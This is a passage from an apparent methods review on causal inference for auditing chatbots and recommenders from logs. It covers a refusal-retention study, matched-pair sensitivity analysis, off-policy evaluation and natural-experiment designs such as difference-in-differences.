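Kireyev applied all these steps to estimate an effect of the system on the user. The data are 354,127 English-language conversations with 15 models, from three pools: chats with a single model in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a sample of general WildChat traffic, and a WildChat sample enriched with risky prompts. Some models appear in two pools, so there are 19 model-and-pool "cells", which Kireyev analysed separately. The treatment is a refusal in the first reply, as labelled by another language model. The outcome is whether the user sends another message in the same conversation. X is a 1,024-number embedding of the opening message and a moderation score for how risky it is. The analysis includes only prompts with a score above 0.01, and the estimand is the ATT, the effect on the conversations that the model actually refused.

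In a worked example, a user asks GPT-4-Turbo for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto* in which one character hypnotises another. GPT-4-Turbo refuses, and the user leaves. The outcome model had predicted a 29.3% chance that the user would send another message if GPT-4-Turbo answered, so the conversation contributes −0.293 divided by the share of refused conversations (0.163), or −1.80. In another conversation, GPT-4-Turbo answered the identical prompt and the user left, although the outcome model had predicted a 37.1% chance of another message. After weighting, this conversation contributes +2.24, because it suggests that the outcome model's predictions were too high. The average over all 36,410 conversations in the cell is −0.134, a drop of 13.4 percentage points in the chance of another message.

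Kireyev treated a cell as precise enough to report if it had at least 500 refusals, an effective sample size of at least 100 and a 95% confidence interval no wider than 12 points. Thirteen cells met all three criteria. The last column below gives a second estimate, from pairs of prompts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and nearly equal moderation scores.

| Model and pool | Change in users writing again, points (95% interval) | Matched pairs only |
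|---|---|---|
| **LMSYS** | | |
| Llama-13b (no chat training) | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) | +1.5 |
| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) | −1.6 |
| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | −12.8 |
| Koala-13b | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) | −10.6 |
| **WildChat, general** | | |
| GPT-4o | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | −8.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) | −1.5 |
| **WildChat, risky** | | |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) | +7.0 |
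| GPT-4o | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) | −2.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) | −6.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) | −0.1 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | −30.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023) | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | −11.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (January 2024) | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) | −3.8 |

Seven cells show significant losses of about 3 to 17 points, and the other six show no clear effect. Adjustment matters most for models like Koala-13b, whose raw gap of 21 points shrinks to 3. The losses for the three GPT-4 releases fall from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points, but their intervals overlap heavily and the users came from different months, so this may not be a real trend. The loss also varies between users of the same model. A refusal by GPT-4o caused a loss of 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in the risky sample.

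Llama-2-13b-chat failed the precision test because it refused so many risky prompts that 757 answered prompts had to represent 1,608 refused ones. The doubly robust estimate was a loss of 24.5 points, more than the raw gap of about 16, with an interval 23.2 points wide. Keeping only prompts with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9 reduced it to 18.0. This method can't audit a model that refuses very predictably, no matter how many conversations are in the log.

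The precision test was easier for other models to pass because Kireyev calculated the interval widths as if all conversations were independent. With clustering by user, four of the 13 intervals are wider than 12 points. The interval for the March 2023 GPT-4 is 21.8 points wide, nearly as wide as the one that led to Llama-2's exclusion.

The positive estimate, for GPT-3.5-Turbo, would look highly significant if its conversations were independent, but clustering multiplies the standard error by 6.55, which is equivalent to dividing the sample size by 43. Kireyev attributes the estimate to persistent users. In this cell, 41% of the follow-ups to a refusal were empty messages, which prompt the model to try again and often succeed, compared with at most 5.5% in every other cell. Of the non-empty follow-ups, 78% repeated or escalated the request, but that share is about the same across the whole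 panel, so the empty messages are better evidence that this cell is unusual. They also show a weakness in the outcome measure, which counts a user who keeps retrying after a refusal as retained.

### Does chance decide which requests the model refuses?

Kireyev's central claim is that, among near-identical prompts, the random sampling of words decides which ones the model refuses. This is convincing for exact duplicates on WildChat, because a stateless model's response doesn't depend on who sent the prompt. In each WildChat cell, at least 99.7% of conversations used the same model version and at least 99.6% the same sampling settings. Something else could still have changed over time, because the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo's refusal rate rose from 8.4% to 25.4% in four months. But adding the date to X moved the estimates by at most 0.13 points. The case is weaker on LMSYS, whose release includes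 neither dates nor sampling settings.

An embedding places prompts on the same subject close together, but a model may refuse one of them because of a single word. One matched pair, with a cosine similarity of 0.90, consists of a request for something bad to say "when cursing at neighbors" and a request for something harmful to say "when destroying someone else's house". If the model refuses one and answers the other, the difference in wording may be the reason. The people who write these two prompts may also differ in how persistent they are.

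Most of the evidence behind the headline estimates comes from prompts that are less alike than these. Vicuna-13b had 537 refusals but only 61 matched pairs. The doubly robust estimates use every conversation, and in most WildChat cells the propensity model, which uses the embedding and moderation score, ranks a random refused prompt above a random answered one about 90% of the time. Refusals therefore depend mostly on what the user asked, and random sampling determines only the borderline cases. Even in those cases the propensity model can be inaccurate. GPT-4-Turbo refused the *Encanto* prompt nine times out of ten, but the fitted propensities for the two conversations in the example were 0.56 and 0.50.

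Restricting the pairs to nearly verbatim copies (a cosine of at least 0.99) gives the fairest test. For the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo, the estimated loss is 11.7 points, close to the headline figure of 13.4. For the January 2024 version, it is 3.3 points, a third of the headline figure, and the interval includes zero. The sampler argument therefore supports the November result fairly well and the January result much less.

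Verbatim copies pose their own problem because they tend to come from the same person. In the three largest risky cells, 77% to 84% of matched pairs came from a single hashed address. This fits the findings of *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), a study of 139,535 WildChat sessions. Users settled into a limited set of phrasings within a few sessions, and the patterns they used early recurred 5 to 50 times more often.

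Suppose a user pastes the same prompt into three new conversations, is refused in the first two, gets an answer in the third, and keeps chatting there. The log contains two refused conversations that ended at once and one answered conversation that continued, so refusals appear to drive people away even though this user never left. The estimate would be right about what happens within each conversation, which is all Kireyev claims, but misleading about whether the platform loses users. If people stop retrying once they get an answer, the answered conversation will also always come after the refused ones, so chance no longer determines the order.

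When Kireyev allowed only pairs from different users, the estimated loss for the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo grew from 11.9 to 27.6 points, and the gain for GPT-3.5-Turbo shrank from 7.0 to 1.9. The average cosine similarity of these pairs was only about 0.90 to 0.93, so the new estimates are hard to compare with the originals. Different users seldom write identical prompts, so an auditor usually has to choose between close matches from one user and looser matches from two. Sampling the model's reply to each logged prompt many times would measure the refusal probabilities directly.

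### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed a sensitivity analysis for matched pairs. It uses a parameter, Γ (gamma), that limits how much a hidden confounder can favour treatment for one member of a pair. If Γ is 2, two conversations that look alike may differ by a factor of up to two in their odds of refusal. When the model refused exactly one of them, the probability that it was a particular one lies in this range:

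1/(1 + Γ) ≤ probability ≤ Γ/(1 + Γ)

Suppose that in 100 pairs only one of the two users wrote again, and that in 70 of these it was the user who got an answer. If Γ is 1 and refusal has no effect, either user is equally likely to be the one who wrote again, so we would expect about 50 such pairs, and 70 is highly significant. If Γ is 2, a hidden confounder could produce about 67 such pairs without any effect of refusal, so 70 would not be surprising. The result stops being significant at the 5% level when Γ reaches about 1.6.

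Kireyev regards a threshold of 3 or more as strong, and six of the 13 cells reach it with at least one kind of matching. The highest is 6.34, for the March 2023 GPT-4. But three of the six, including GPT-4o-mini's 4.94 in general traffic and Koala-13b's 3.13, come from pairs matched only on moderation score, a method that paired a request for code "to destroy world" with an exam question about a facial nerve. The headline estimates for those two models are not significant. A high threshold means that a particular comparison is hard to overturn, but the doubly robust estimate could still be wrong.

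An odds ratio of 3 is not very large for a factor that affects refusals. A prompt that a model refuses 60% of the time has 13.5 times the refusal odds of one that it refuses 10% of the time, and a small change of wording could cause that difference. Γ should be close to 1 for exact duplicates sent at the same settings, but 3 seems a modest allowance for loosely matched prompts.

Mislabelled refusals are a separate problem, especially partial ones, in which the model declines but offers something else. When Kireyev labelled refusals using only WildGuard, an open classifier, the three GPT-4 releases still showed significant losses (13.8, 11.8 and 6.8 points), although the confidence intervals weren't clustered by user. Vicuna-13b's loss fell from 7.1 to 1.8 points and was no longer significant. Llama-13b, which had shown no effect, now showed a small but significant loss of 2.4 points. Kireyev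 had taken Llama-13b's earlier null result as a sign that users react to refusals mainly when a model has had safety training, but that interpretation depends on which classifier labels the refusals.

### Curious questions and imperfect matches

Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, also studied how a system affects its users. They tested whether users respond with more curiosity when a chatbot asks a curious question, which invites reflection or explanation ("What assumptions are you making?"), than when it asks an ordinary one, which only moves the task along ("What format should I use?"). They paired each curious question with the most similar ordinary one from the same model family and broad topic, based on features such as the length of the user's previous message and of the model's reply.

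In matched pairs from WildChat, a language model judged the user's next message to be curious 12.1 percentage points more often after a curious question. The difference was 9.5 points in LMSYS and 13.7 in ShareGPT, another collection of shared chats. Borah and colleagues call these results adjusted associations, not effects, because the matched conversations still differed in other ways. Replies with curious questions were much longer, with a standardised difference of 0.81 in WildChat and 0.64 in ShareGPT, and longer replies may themselves draw out longer and more thoughtful responses. In LMSYS, reply length was well balanced, but the user's previous message still differed by 0.51.

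Matching on total conversation length is also questionable because length includes everything after the question, so the treatment can affect it. If a curious question keeps people talking, matching on length compares conversations that contain one with others that went on equally long for different reasons. This could hide part of the effect or create a false one.

A separate sample, with a looser definition of curiosity, also does not confirm the result. Users were slightly less curious than the comparison group in the first three messages after a curious question and slightly more curious in the fifth, but every interval included zero. Borah and colleagues suggest that curiosity may emerge with a delay, but noise could produce the same pattern.

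Both studies assume unconfoundedness, but Borah and colleagues are more cautious than Kireyev about the word "effect." Kireyev can name a source of chance variation, the sampler, at least for identical prompts. Borah and colleagues instead compare questions that a model asked in different conversations, and whatever made a curious question appropriate in one conversation may also have made the user curious.

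### Studies of how systems respond to users

Few log studies from 2025 and 2026 examine how quality, tone or refusals vary with a user's language, country or writing style, and those few make little or no statistical adjustment. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) uses complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A Gemini model rated the safety of 15,555 health conversations, and the share rated high-risk ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan.

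These rates are raw, as the study tested associations without matching or weighting. It emphasised the size of the associations over their p-values because many conversations came from the same users. General health information made up 48.9% of health conversations in Nigeria but 31.2% in Pakistan. Between 8% and 12% of general information conversations were high-risk, compared with 33% to 48% of those about symptoms or existing conditions. The mix of questions could therefore explain part of the gap between the countries. Comparing the countries within each type of question would be an easy first adjustment.

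Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, adjusted a little more, estimating how likely three companion chatbots were to respond in each of seven ways, such as giving advice or asking a follow-up question, given which of five states the user's latest message expressed. GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of users with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness. But five states are a coarse summary of what a distressed person has written, and the GPT-4.1 data come from only 110 participants. Chu and colleagues describe the comparisons between groups of users as exploratory.

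For writing style, Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured in WildChat how far ChatGPT mirrors its users. For a feature t, such as a particular noun or a class of function words like prepositions, the measure is:

Pr(reply contains t | message contains t) − Pr(reply contains t)

In English, ChatGPT scored 0.442 for mirroring its users' common nouns and 0.068 for mirroring their function words. Users scored 0.141 and 0.035 for mirroring ChatGPT. The model mirrored its users more than they mirrored it in all eight languages that Blevins tested. Subtracting the baseline accounts for how common a word is but not for topic. A reply to a question about databases will contain "table" whether or not the model is copying the user's style, so the score for nouns probably largely reflects subject matter. The result for function words is smaller but better evidence of stylistic mirroring.

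Researchers who want to estimate how a prompt's wording affects the reply have tended to rewrite prompts rather than adjust for differences between conversations. Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, considered adjusting WildChat conversations for prompt features to find out whether politeness changes the length of a reply, but decided against it because any list of features leaves out some of the text. Instead, they had GPT-4-Turbo change the politeness of 15,961 prompts and ran both versions. The polite versions got replies about 14 tokens shorter, out of nearly 500. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, produced 190,911 variants of real English writing prompts at different levels of fluency. Across 34 open models, the least fluent prompts got substantially worse responses than the most fluent.

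There is also a technical reason to avoid matching when the treatment is a property of the text, such as politeness or language. The embedding then encodes the treatment, so a propensity model can separate the two groups almost perfectly, and overlap disappears. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) proposes learning a representation that keeps enough of the text to adjust for confounding but discards enough to restore overlap. This is less of a problem for attributes stored outside the text. For example, *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022) matched submissions to a machine-learning conference to study how authors' details relate to acceptance.

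### A possible design for WildChat

An auditor could use WildChat to study whether a model refuses requests in Russian more often than similar requests in English. The treatment is the language of the opening message, and the outcome is a refusal in the first reply. Content is a confounder because the aim is to test whether the model treats similar requests alike. The estimand is the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), which is the effect on the requests that people wrote in Russian.

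The auditor would first limit the data to one model version and remove automated traffic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found large spikes in daily conversations late in the WildChat-4.8M data, so it used only conversations from before September 2024. To stop the embedding from revealing the language, the auditor could translate the Russian messages into English, and translate the English messages into Russian and back so that both groups contain translation artifacts. Moderation scores should also come from the translated text, because the classifier may rate the same request differently in different languages.

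The remaining steps are the same as above: matching on the embedding, score and month, checking balance, reading the closest pairs, and clustering by hashed address. Speakers of both languages should check the refusal labels. A translator may soften slang or threats, which would make some Russian requests look milder than the original text the model received. Reading the pairs is probably the best way to notice this.

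Refusals are rare, so the sample has to be large. Detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.5% with 80% power takes about 7,700 conversations in each language if all are independent, and four times as many if clustering doubles the standard error. Restricting the study to risky prompts would reduce the number needed, but the result would apply only to those prompts.

The auditor can also use WildChat to check the method. If the service passed only the text to the model, the user's country can affect refusals only through what the user wrote. The auditor can run the same procedure on English prompts from two countries, where a perfect adjustment would leave no gap in refusal rates beyond chance. Any larger gap would come from differences in wording that the embedding did not capture, and a Russian–English difference of about that size would not be good evidence of unequal treatment.

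## Using the randomness already in the system

Kireyev's study of refusals relied on the randomness in how a chatbot picks its words. WildChat doesn't record how likely each refusal was, so Kireyev had to estimate that from the prompts. An operator can often do better. The same prompt may get a warm reply one day and a cool one the next, and some recommenders occasionally put a random item in a list. Each of these events is a small experiment on one user, and the operator can preserve it by logging what happened and how likely it was at the time.

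This randomness varies what the system does, so it helps auditors estimate how the system affects users. It doesn't help them estimate how the system responds to a user's attribute, because it doesn't vary who the user is. An auditor can study that by replaying prompts with the attribute altered.

### Logged bandit feedback

The usual format for such records is logged bandit feedback. Each record contains the context x, such as the user's request; the action a that the system took; the probability π₀(a | x) that it would take that action in that context; and the reward r, which is the outcome. The rewards that other actions would have produced are missing. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), where a gambler learns only what the chosen machine pays.

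Analysts use these records to estimate how well a different policy would have done, a policy being a rule that gives the probability of each action in each context. This is off-policy evaluation, and its basic tool is the inverse-propensity estimator. For a new policy π and n records:

V(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] rᵢ

Suppose a support chatbot gives a long answer to 80% of novices and 20% of experts, and the log holds 500 of each. Of the users who get a long answer, 280 of the 400 novices and 40 of the 100 experts are satisfied, a raw rate of 64%. To estimate what would happen if everyone got a long answer, the analyst divides each group's count of satisfied users by that group's probability of getting a long answer. That gives 280/0.8 + 40/0.2 = 550 satisfied users out of 1,000, or 55%.

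The method works well when there are few actions. Early uses included choosing among a few news stories for Yahoo's home page, as Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) describe in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) keeps the number small for a chatbot by treating its choice of tool and style as the action and ignoring its exact words. However, the study had to reconstruct the action probabilities from features of each turn and user, so it again relies on the unconfoundedness assumption.

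### When every response is unique

If the action is the full text of a reply, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). If each token in a 300-token reply had a probability of 0.8, the whole reply had a probability of about 10⁻²⁹, so the log will almost certainly never contain it twice. The estimator uses only the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's, but small differences between the two also multiply across tokens. If the new model makes each of the 300 tokens 5% more likely, the reply gets a weight of more than two million.

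*VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, notes that the variance of these weights grows exponentially with response length. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) measured the problem on competition mathematics questions by comparing a model's output probabilities before and after it received feedback on a first attempt. The average log ratio was 0.13 per token but 142 per response, or a factor of about 10⁶².

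In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested whether such weights could rank five versions of a chatbot on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, treating GPT-5's ratings as the truth. A standard form of the inverse-propensity estimator ordered pairs of versions correctly 38% of the time, worse than guessing. Generating new replies and scoring them with a calibrated model judge gave the correct order 94% of the time.

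The recalculated probabilities were unreliable. One of the five versions was a clone of the model that produced the log, so all its weights should have been 1, but errors in the probabilities cut the effective sample size to 26% of the actual one. The log also had poor coverage. For the versions that differed from the logged model, only 19% to 49% of logged replies resembled what they would typically write. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% to over 80%, but accuracy reached only 47%, because no weighting can supply replies that the log doesn't contain. Landesberg and Narayan think the method may still work for short outputs, choices among tools, or nearly identical models.

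An auditor can also weight replies by meaning. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) embeds the old and new models' replies and weights the old ones so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to the new ones. It then uses human ratings of the old replies to correct a model judge's ratings of the new ones. This requires no probabilities, but the auditor must have replies from the new model, and the judge must make similar errors on replies with similar embeddings.

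### Logging what the user could have seen

Athey and colleagues ask the narrower question of how one feature of the output, such as warmth, affects users. Their method requires the log to also include at least one alternative output that the system could have shown but did not, and the ratio of the probabilities of the shown output and the alternative. They call the result logged counterfactual exposures.

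Suppose a chatbot drafts one warm and one cool reply, then picks between them at random, with the cool one three times as likely. It happens to show the warm one. Within the pair, the warm reply had a probability of 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, so its weight is 1/0.25 = 4. The cool reply would have had a weight of 1/0.75 = 1.33. If Pᵢ is the probability of the reply that user i saw and n is the number of pairs with one reply of each kind, the estimate is:

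Effect = (1/n) { Σ(warm shown) Yᵢ/Pᵢ − Σ(cool shown) Yᵢ/Pᵢ }

This works even when hidden traits affect both the choice of reply and the outcome. Suppose 80% of lonely users and 40% of busy users write again, whether the reply is warm or cool. The system gives lonely users the warm reply with 75% probability and busy users the cool reply with 75% probability, and the log doesn't record who is lonely.

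| Users | Reply shown | Conversations | Wrote again | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | Warm | 300 | 240 | 1.33 | 320 |
| Lonely | Cool | 100 | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Busy | Warm | 100 | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| Busy | Cool | 300 | 120 | 1.33 | 160 |

In the raw data, 70% of users write again after a warm reply and 50% after a cool one, but the weighted totals are 480 for both, so the estimated effect is zero. The auditor doesn't need the first column, because the logged odds already reflect whatever the system had inferred about the user. Hidden traits may influence which two replies the system drafts, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because the system then picks between them at random, using the logged odds.

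The estimand, which Athey and colleagues call a conditional treatment-averaged causal effect, averages over users and over the pairs of replies the system produced for them. No two users need to have seen the same reply. The analysis drops pairs of two warm or two cool replies because they contain no contrast. If the auditor left them in as zeros and they made up 40% of the log, an estimated effect of 10 points would shrink to 6. Comparing users who had two warm replies with users who had two cool ones would be worse, because it would reintroduce bias from the difference between lonely and busy people.

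Athey and colleagues illustrate the method with an algebraic example rather than real data. In the example, a recommender chooses pitches for loans, and people who like concrete pitches both see more of them and approve more loans. In a simple regression, part of that difference between people appears as an effect of concreteness. Adjusting for recorded preferences removes the error unless the recommender also uses a trait missing from the log. The comparison within pairs is correct in both cases. The example shows what follows from the assumptions, but not how often real systems satisfy them.

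The example also suggests a check on ordinary adjusted estimates. An output the user never saw cannot affect what the user did. If its features still predict the outcome after adjustment, something about the user or the other features of the outputs is probably confounding the estimate.

### Resampling replies

Most chatbots don't draft two replies and choose between them. Athey and colleagues suggest that the operator call the model twice, show one reply, and use the two replies' log probabilities to calculate the odds that each would be shown. These odds are wrong if the two replies are independent draws. Drawing the warm reply first and the cool one second is as likely as the opposite order, so each had an even chance of being shown, and both should have a weight of 2. With the weights of 4 and 1.33 from the earlier case, an auditor would report an effect of 80 points even if 60% of users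 wrote again after either reply. Those weights are right only if the system fixes the pair first and then chooses between them with odds of three to one, as the last stage of a recommender might.

When the log has no probabilities, the auditor can estimate them by running the model again on the saved prompt and context. Each new reply needs only a label, warm or cool. The auditor could run the model a fixed number of times and use the share of replies of the kind that the user saw, but dividing by a noisy share makes the weights too large on average. Athey and colleagues avoid this by continuing until that kind of reply has appeared r times. If this takes T runs, then:

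E[T/r] = 1/P, with variance (1 − P)/(rP²)

If P is 0.25 and r is 5, the auditor needs about 20 runs, and the estimated weight averages exactly 4 with a standard deviation of about 1.5. Prompts that almost always produce the same kind of reply need many more runs and add little information, so Athey and colleagues drop them. The result then covers only prompts that are reasonably likely to produce either kind of reply.

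Athey and colleagues apply these weights only to pairs that differ. But when the draws are independent, keeping only those pairs already makes either member of a pair equally likely to be the one in the log. The auditor should therefore either keep only the differing pairs and weight them equally, or keep every retained prompt and use the resampled weights.

Resampling also requires the same model version, prompt and settings as the original conversation. The auditor can test this by taking the prompts that produce a warm reply 30% of the time on resampling and checking whether about 30% of the original users received one. Open models can remain available indefinitely, but providers retire some closed ones, and recommenders may change too often for later resampling to be valid.

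### What else varies with warmth

The sampler chooses a whole reply, and warm replies may also be longer, more flattering or less factual. The estimate for warmth includes the effects of all these differences. In a linear model with warmth and length, the effect per unit of warmth is:

Warmth effect + length effect × (average gap in length / average gap in warmth)

If warmth itself adds 2 percentage points to the share of users who write again, and the extra length that comes with it adds 3, the estimate will be 5. This correctly predicts what would happen if the system always showed the warmer of its two drafts. It may not predict the effect of adding "be friendly" to the system prompt, which might produce a different kind of warm reply.

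An auditor who wants to isolate the effect of warmth could keep only pairs whose replies are equally long, but would also have to match the replies on every other feature that matters. If warmer replies are always longer, no such pairs exist. Comparing groups of users is also difficult. Warmth may seem to affect teenagers more than adults because the system offers teenagers pairs in a different range of warmth, even if both groups would react identically to the same pair. Athey and colleagues recommend holding the pair's average level of the feature fixed.

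It's easy to read too much into variation between runs. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) studied a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using software tools. No users were involved, so the study doesn't measure how users affect the system or how the system affects users. In 515 combinations of model and task, the model had at least one success and one failure. Lee defined a task's canonical tools as those that appeared in more than half of successful runs, excluding runs from the model's own family. In the 488 combinations with enough data, successful runs were 0.060 closer to this set than failed runs, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Lee concludes that departing from the canonical tools causes failure.

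The random draws differed between runs of the same model on the same task, but they determined both the choice of tools and the result. When a run has gone wrong for some other reason, the model may try to recover by using unusual tools. The gap in similarity was indistinguishable from zero 10%, 25% and 50% of the way through, and had reached 0.039 by the end. Lee interprets this as gradual drift that leads to failure, but the data would look much the same if runs strayed because they were already failing. The measure also partly reflects whether a run finished. In the paper's example, one of the three canonical tools is the command that declares the task done, so a run that never reaches it automatically scores lower.

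Lee acknowledges that something unrecorded could raise both similarity and success, and proposes an experiment that would steer some runs back towards the canonical tools partway through. Lee used a regression to predict that restarting stray runs would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but did not restart any runs to test this. An auditor studying warmth is in a somewhat better position, because the user's reaction comes after the reply is complete and so can't have caused its warmth.

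### Random insertions in a recommendation log

Some recommenders randomise on purpose. KuaiRand, a public dataset from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, comes from a system that sometimes replaced a randomly chosen video in a user's list with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, used these insertions to check the averages a platform might calculate from its ordinary log, such as how much of a typical cooking video people watch. Viewing is a response to what the recommender shows, so the causal direction is from system to user.

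For a fair comparison, both logs include only the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. People watched an average of 33.6% of a video in the ordinary log and 13.3% in the random one. Across 38 categories, the ordinary log's averages were off by a mean of 19.4 percentage points. Most of this error was a general overstatement, and subtracting it left an error of 4.9 points. The category rankings were fairly similar, with seven categories in the top ten of both logs. An auditor who used only the ordinary log would therefore badly overstate how much people watch, but would have a rough idea of which categories they watch most.

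Zhang and colleagues attribute about 73% of the gap to differences in how people watched the same videos and 27% to differences in the mix of videos within categories. They don't treat this split as causal. Recommenders send videos to people who are likely to enjoy them, which probably explains much of the 73%, but position in the list, timing and the user's mood could also contribute.

A few days of random insertions can be enough to correct later figures. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap for each category from 22 to 30 April 2022 and subtracted it from the ordinary averages for 1 to 8 May. This reduced the average error from 18.5 points to 2.5, while applying a single correction to all categories reduced it to 5.3. Subtracting each user's own average viewing, a common adjustment, did not reliably improve the choice of top categories.

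The cohort includes only about half of the eligible users in the ordinary log, because each user had to have watched videos from at least five categories. KuaiRand also doesn't record which video each insertion replaced, so an auditor can't form the pairs that Athey and colleagues need. The insertions randomise which video a person sees, but each video's category is fixed, so a category's average also reflects the other characteristics of its videos.

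An estimate can be imprecise even when the auditor knows the exact probabilities. In simulations where the recommender rarely showed some videos to some users, weighting by the true probabilities reduced the effective sample size to 5.3% of the records. Weighting gave an error of 5.2 points in the pattern across categories, compared with 2.1 points for subtracting each user's average.

### Estimating influence without random actions

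An outside auditor may have neither probabilities nor random insertions. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, show that the auditor can sometimes use randomness in users' behaviour instead. They too study the effect of the system on its users. Let xₜ be what a user watches in week t and uₜ what the platform recommends:

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(uₜ₋₁) + ξₜ

uₜ = h(xₜ) + r(uₜ₋₁)

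The function g is the platform's influence, and ξₜ is an outside shock to viewing, such as a news event or a new trend. The platform's rule, given by h and r, may involve no randomness. People who watch more cooking videos also get more recommendations for them, so an auditor can't tell habit from the platform's influence.

Suppose two users watched the same amount of cooking this week, but one watched far more last week because relatives were visiting. The platform still recommends more cooking to that user because of last week's viewing. If this user then watches more next week, the recommendations are the likely reason, since this week's viewing was the same. The comparison depends on two shocks in a row. The first makes the recommendations differ, and the second brings this week's viewing to the same level. Cheng and colleagues prove that two consecutive shocks are enough to identify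 the effect, provided they can move viewing to any level and the platform responds to them sufficiently. One shock is generally not enough, but it can suffice if all the relationships are linear, the auditor observes at least two earlier weeks, and the shock reaches every kind of recommendation.

The assumptions are demanding. One is that last week's viewing affects next week's only through this week's viewing and recommendations, so a lasting taste for cooking would confound the estimate unless the auditor's measure of the user's current state captured it. The main version of the theorem also requires the shocks to be independent, so it doesn't cover a craze that lasts for weeks.

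Cheng and colleagues tried the approach on a simulated platform with 1,000 items and 2,000 users. They estimated the average rating that one user would give if the platform recommended a particular topic. When they held only the previous step fixed, two analyses gave estimates of 4.74 and 4.68, close to the true value of about 4.76. But the simulated users' ratings depended on their last three recommendations. When Cheng and colleagues held all three steps fixed, they could not calculate an estimate, because 4 of the 27 combinations they needed never occurred in 751 rounds.

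## Natural experiments from updates, rollouts and outages

Even if an operator never logged the probabilities of its system's replies, an auditor can treat each of the many changes made to the system as a natural experiment. Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* describes a natural experiment as random, or nearly random, variation combined with records that somebody was keeping anyway. In its main example, the United States drew birth dates by lot to decide the order in which it drafted young men for the Vietnam War. Joshua Angrist used the lottery and Social Security records to estimate that veterans earned about 15% less than comparable non-veterans. A software update involves no lottery, so the auditor has to argue that nothing else important changed at the same time.

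Natural experiments can arise when operators update a model or occasionally withdraw an update, launch a feature in one country or subscription plan before another, or change their content policies. They can also arise when a government bans a service or a company changes owners. A staged launch is most useful if the operator picks the early users at random, which makes it an experiment, and least useful if they volunteer. An outage stops the log as well as the service, so the auditor needs an outcome recorded elsewhere or after the service returns. Outages can also serve as instruments for how much people use a system. Age restrictions create thresholds, so they are better suited to regression discontinuity.

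Most updates, rollouts and outages, like the randomness in a chatbot's replies, mainly show how the system affects its users. With an extra step, an auditor can also use them to study how the system responds to a user's attribute.

### Trends, comparison groups and synthetic controls

The simplest design is an interrupted time series. The auditor fits a trend to the outcome before the event, extends it, and measures how far the later data depart from it:

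Yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − t₀)Dₜ + εₜ

Dₜ is 0 before the event at time t₀ and 1 from then on, so c is the jump at the event and d is the change in slope. Suppose a chatbot's refusal rate falls steadily from 6.0% to 5.1% over ten weeks, then is 7.0% in week 11, just after an update. If the old trend had continued, the rate would have been 5.0%, so the estimated jump is 2.0 percentage points. Subtracting the ten-week average instead would give 1.45. But if a news story in week 11 led people to ask about weapons, the auditor can't separate its effect from the update's.

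Difference-in-differences deals with such events by adding a group that the update did not reach:

Effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose the operator updates the model for its paid plan but not yet for its free plan.

| | Refused before | Refused after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid plan (updated) | 5.0% | 9.0% | +4.0 |
| Free plan (not updated) | 6.0% | 7.5% | +1.5 |

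The estimated effect is 4.0 − 1.5 = 2.5 points. The two plans may have quite different users, because the method subtracts any constant difference between them. It relies instead on parallel trends, the assumption that without the update both groups would have changed by the same amount:

E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | treated] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | comparison]

If outcomes on the two plans would have moved in parallel without the update, the result is the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), here the effect on paid users in the weeks after the update. The auditor can check whether outcomes moved in parallel in earlier weeks, but not whether they would have kept doing so without the update.

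Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale. The free plan's 1.5-point rise was a quarter of its starting rate. If the paid plan would also have risen by a quarter, to 6.25%, the effect would be 2.75 points. When two groups start at different levels and the outcome is moving, their trends can't be parallel in both absolute and relative terms, so the auditor has to choose one scale and defend the choice.

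If no single comparison group has a similar history, the auditor can build a synthetic control, a weighted average of unaffected groups that matches the treated group before the event:

Effect at time t = Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ, with every wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

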